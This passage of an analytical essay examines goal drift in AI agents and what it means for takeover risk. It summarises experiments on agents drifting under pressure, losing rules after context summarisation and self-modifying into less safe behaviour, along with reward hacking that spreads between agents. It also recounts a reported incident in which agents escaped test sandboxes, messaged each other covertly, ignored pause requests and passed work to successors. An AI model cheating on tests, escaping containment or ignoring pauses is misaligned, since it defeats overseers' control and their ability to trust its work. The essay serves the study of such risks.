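Suppose a dangerous goal does serious harm only if the AI keeps it for ten stages after adopting it. If the chance that the AI's goal changes at each stage is *d*, the chance that the AI adopts a new goal at a given stage and keeps it for the next ten is *d*(1 − *d*)^10.

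| Chance of change at each stage | Chance of adopting a new goal and keeping it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 9% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.05% |

Moderate drift carries the most risk when the harm depends on an AI picking up a new goal and keeping it long enough to do damage. A very stable AI rarely picks up a new goal, and a very unstable one soon drops it. But if the harm comes from the AI acquiring resources that are useful for nearly any goal, instability gives much less protection.

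All these calculations treat each change as independent of the others, which is unlikely, partly because some AIs may be much more stable than others. If half of them never change and the other half have a 10% chance of changing at each stage, the average chance is still 5%, but 56% of plans survive instead of 36%.

New goals also tend to develop from what training has already put into the model rather than arise at random. A harmless model may therefore be likely to drift to another harmless goal, while a flaw in training could make many of a model's later goals dangerous.

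Copies of one model may also share a dangerous goal. If each of 20 agents has a 2% chance of being dangerous and their goals are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one is dangerous, and usually only one will be. If they all share one goal, the chance of any danger is only 2%, but then all 20 are dangerous. The average number of dangerous agents is 0.4 in both cases, but a shared goal would be worse if a takeover needed many agents to cooperate.

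### Agents under pressure

In *Technical Report*, an early measurement of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Menon and colleagues later used the same simulation. The agent's instructions were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In one experiment, over 30 rounds of trading, the agent received news stories and emails that favored the opposite goal but never directly told it to switch.

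Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with one without such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using 20 random variations of each setup. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal reduced drift sharply.

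Another experiment is closer to the paperclip argument. It tested whether an instrumental goal could turn into a permanent one, a change called intrinsification. The agent's overall goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size. The longer this first phase lasted, the worse agents were at switching back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little after 64. Agents more often kept polluting stocks they already owned than bought new ones.

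One possible explanation is that the AI had come to value money for its own sake. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one long, meaningless message of the same length. Drift fell in nearly every case, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies the record contained, the worse the agents did afterwards. The researchers took this as suggestive evidence that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior. Unlike an agent that values money, one that keeps making money out of habit has no particular reason to defend its money-making against interference.

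Models released later in 2025 resisted the same pressure much better. Menon and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. The others often identified the goal correctly and invested new money to match it, but didn't sell the investments they had inherited.

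The results also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from a model that had drifted.

### The direction of drift

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied which values agents drift toward. They gave coding agents a rule that favored one value over another, followed by 12 programming requests. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to make a payment service fast by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was adding the check in all ten runs. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, the model didn't drift.

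Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy under pressure, and towards security in another experiment. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, which Saebo and colleagues suggest may reflect weaker safety training. They tested only three models on three pairs of values, using small programs and somewhat artificial rules.

In these experiments, the written instruction was less stable than the values the model learned in training. This is partly reassuring, because a model with good values might drift back to them after someone gives it a harmful goal, but bad values could also return in the same way, whatever the instructions say. Someone could also misdirect a well-meaning agent by inventing a security problem for it to fix.

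### Lost rules and changed models

Agents on long jobs also lose instructions when the record of the task gets too long and the software running the agent replaces the older part with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models standing rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something the rules forbade. The models never broke a rule that was still in view, but they broke the rules 30% of the time after the software had summarized the record.

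The summaries seem to explain the difference. In five of the models, agents never broke a rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for ordinary company policies and by only 6 for safety rules, such as not deleting a live database, which models often follow without being told. Putting the rule back after every summary eliminated the violations.

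Chen's agents had forgotten an instruction, not developed a new final goal. A forgotten rule could still cause a disaster if people were relying on it to restrain a powerful agent, but this kind of drift is easier to fix than a change in what the model values.

Changes that an agent makes to itself can last longer. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents designed to improve through experience. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarized strategies from its past programming tasks and consulted them in later work. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before it had these notes and 54.4% after three rounds of collecting strategies, although its parameters hadn't changed.

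Models that changed their own parameters also became less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they had made up, and all of them did worse on safety tests than before. The decline was gradual in the two models whose training the researchers followed for 200 steps. One agent that operated a computer had refused harmful instructions and avoided fraudulent websites, but lost both habits after training itself.

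Unlike Gandhi in the pill thought experiment, these systems changed themselves without first comparing their current values with the ones they would end up with. The argument that an agent will protect its goal therefore doesn't rule out this kind of drift.

Training by developers can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior. Learning to cheat can also lead to wider misbehavior, such as cooperating with malicious people, according to Failure First's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a summary of research by MacDiarmid and colleagues. But developers can also use training to make a model safer, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Sonnet 4 on ethical advice.

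### Cheating that spreads

An agent can also drift because of what other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

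| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after a reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, and the rates varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

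Vaid then tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem, where agents couldn't see their teammates' work. Within the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the habit seems to have depended mostly on the conversation.

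In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbors, but none of that work was marked as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Anyone who treated such agents as independent would badly underestimate the chance that many misbehave together. But when honest agents posted warnings, 12% cheated after three rounds, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents did.

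These agents may not have changed their goals. They might have taken an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating was allowed, or they might have been trying to pass the tests all along and learned how from the cheat. In either case, testing the same model alone would have given a misleadingly good result, even though its parameters never changed.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to leave one another messages. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the patterns that contributed to the incident. Some agents stopped thinking about their own task and began seeking access, credentials and information that might help the group.

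This resembles what TekhneMakre predicted, since agents dropped their original task and went on pursuing things useful for many purposes. Their gains could also outlast them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that as one agent's computing budget ran down, it handed its accumulated work to a successor with more resources. But the agents also interfered with one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause, so they weren't working smoothly towards a single end. Much of what they did was still an attempt to beat the test they had started with.

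It is unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined in may therefore have been unusually easy to persuade. Bad examples also don't persuade every agent to cheat. In a test of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, a shared library automatically stored fraudulent proofs alongside real ones, but only 14% of the agents cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

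### Which side each kind of drift favors

Drift within a task mostly weakens the paperclip argument, because it interrupts long plans and ends with the conversation. But it strengthens the argument where people depend on written instructions to keep an agent under control. The weakening effect may not last, because customers want agents that finish long jobs. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make agents steadier, and newer models already resist pressure better. In the simple model, cutting the chance of change at each stage from 5% to 1% raises the chance that a 20-stage plan keeps its goal from 36% to 82%.

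Further training could make catastrophe less or more likely, because it is the most direct way for people to correct a bad goal but can also spoil a good one in every copy of the AI at once. Much depends on whether developers repeat their safety tests after each round of training, and whether those tests can detect a model that behaves well only because it is being tested.

Drift through other agents and through self-modification more clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Both can happen without a developer choosing or checking the change, and agents can pass on what they have gained even when they don't keep the same goal. In Vaid's experiments, a fresh agent mostly lost the habit of cheating, which limits how far such drift can go. That limit would disappear if developers, or the agents themselves, trained the next model on the accepted work, because a habit from one conversation could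 then become part of every copy.
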